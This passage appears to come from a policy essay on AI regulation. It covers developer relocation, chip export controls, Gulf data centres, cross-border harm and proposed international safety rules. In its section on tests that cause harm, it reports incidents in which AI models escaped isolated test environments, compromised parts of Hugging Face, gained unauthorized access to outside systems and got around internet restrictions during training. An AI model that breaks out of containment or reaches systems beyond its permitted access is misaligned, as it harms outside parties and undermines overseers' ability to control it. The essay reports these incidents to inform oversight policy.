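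A frontier company could hardly leave the United States in secret. It would need millions of chips, and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. At 5,000 per batch, even one million chips would take 200 undetected shipments. The employees could leave without the chips, but they would then need new ones, and chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software. Any large bank that wants to do business in the United States would also have to avoid the company. Redwood concludes that developers cannot credibly threaten to relocate as a way to prevent regulation.

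The export controls on Anthropic's models support Redwood's view of how willing the government is to act, but they do not show that courts would uphold every power it might use. IEEPA has an exception for "informational materials," which a court relied on in 2020 to block restrictions on the video app TikTok, and a company could argue that model weights qualify. Redwood does address the later ruling against Trump's tariffs, arguing that the case is different because tariffs are taxes, not outright prohibitions.

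A president may also choose not to use these powers, and might sympathize with a company that wanted to escape a law the president disliked. Researchers can leave one at a time and start new companies abroad. The argument also does not cover developers that are already foreign, such as France's Mistral or China's Moonshot AI.

Redwood's argument is also about complete departures. A developer that only wants to avoid one rule can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and move one stage of its work. Redwood expects the government to resist gradual moves too, but has no good estimate of how much computing each company already uses abroad. A company that cannot leave can still warn that regulation will help China, the argument that weakened the executive order.

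### Chips in the Gulf

The Gulf states are the most ambitious new hosts for AI computing. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and several American partners plan to use 1 gigawatt of it. Saudi Arabia founded its own AI company, Humain, the same month. Both countries can offer cheap energy, state money and fast permits.

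The UAE and Saudi Arabia cannot offer advanced American chips without the US government's permission. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing system for these chips that sorted countries by perceived risk, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes. It would also have required American companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The Trump administration dropped that system but kept the power to license individual exports. In November 2025 it authorized the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips use about 70 megawatts. That is less than 2 percent of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity, so the UAE would need approval for many more chips to fill it.

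The United States has influence over a host country such as the United Arab Emirates because it controls future chip shipments, but the host controls the site where the chips are installed. Emirati officials could cut off the power or demand access to the building, and American officials could respond only by withholding chips or support, or by ordering an American company to stop work there. The host gains leverage as more chips arrive, although chips age quickly and the host will want replacements.

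The Gulf's offer has little to do with lax rules on dangerous models. A model trained in Abu Dhabi would still have to meet the rules of every market where the developer sold it. The greater risk comes from models that a developer never releases, because it could run them for a Gulf government under terms that no evaluator or foreign regulator sees.

### Tests that cause harm outside the laboratory

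Uber's failed test in Tempe killed one person and caused no direct physical harm in other states. But a released model can reach users in dozens of countries within hours, and someone in one country can use it to attack another. Burnham said in November 2026 that a recent attack on Britain's welfare department appeared, from its speed and nature, to have relied on AI tools. Investigators had not yet established the cause.

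In the ten-unit example, a state that loosened its rules alone gained if all the activity moved there and less than 75 percent of the harm fell within its borders. If a model caused harm in proportion to population, the United States would bear about 4 percent of it and Britain less than 1 percent. If the harm were proportional to economic output, the American share would be roughly a quarter. These are crude estimates, since a particular attack might hit only one country. But they suggest that if developers can move easily, even the largest host bears too little of the harm to have the incentive for caution that Revesz described.

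Unreleased models can also cause harm beyond where they are tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during a test, after the company accidentally connected them to the internet. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety.

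Within weeks of a similar incident, an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In September, OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, then tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely once employees start using them.

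Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the September incident seems to have been minor. But the incidents undermine the assumption that a government can contain the danger by restricting tests to remote places. If a data center's isolation fails, a model running there can reach Hugging Face's servers as easily from the desert as from San Francisco. A market-access rule also comes too late to prevent harm during testing, just as FDA approval came too late to protect the children in the Kano trial.

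OpenAI chose to stop and chose when to resume. Its willingness to accept a disadvantage is evidence against the view that competition always makes companies ignore danger. But the case shows how much depends on the company, because a developer that hid a similar incident or considered it unimportant might have continued.

### Proposals for common minimum rules

OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its proposed remedy, in which all developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going beyond agreed capability limits. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the limits or what would count as passing, and competitors would find it hardest to agree on these points.

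In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment is only "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it, and it covers no Chinese developer.

Marwala proposes that countries recognize one another's safety certificates and, before a model can enter the market, require auditable records of how the company trained and tested it. Mutual recognition would spare developers repeated tests, but it would also let them choose the most lenient certifier, the danger Ahern saw in Europe's sandboxes. Marwala's plan therefore needs a common standard and some way to check the certifiers.

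Britain wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Burnham has proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

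The second and third principles address the central weakness of a voluntary system, which is that outsiders see only what a company shows them. They could also cover internal deployment if governments wrote them to apply before release. One reason to do so is that the institute's leaders told Burnham, in the letter Faisal quotes, that there was no known way to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend.

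Britain has not yet put these principles into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. By waiting, the government avoids passing a rule that other countries might undercut. But waiting also weakens Burnham's position, because Britain could now require Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to admit independent testers.

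*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. But the countries with the most advanced developers would have to agree to any deal. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight schedule among the obstacles. Chatham House considers minimum global rules impossible without the United States.

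Chatham House is too pessimistic about release. Britain, the EU and other large markets could agree on what a developer must show before it sells a model to their citizens, and American companies would have a strong reason to comply, as they do with the AI Act. China's open models would be harder to control, because users can run downloaded weights without the developer's help. Chatham House is largely right about training, testing and internal deployment. The governments that host the developers have to make and enforce the rules for those stages, and most leading developers are in the United States and China.

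The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards would add the most if they covered unreleased models, because EU and American state laws deal mainly with models already on the market.
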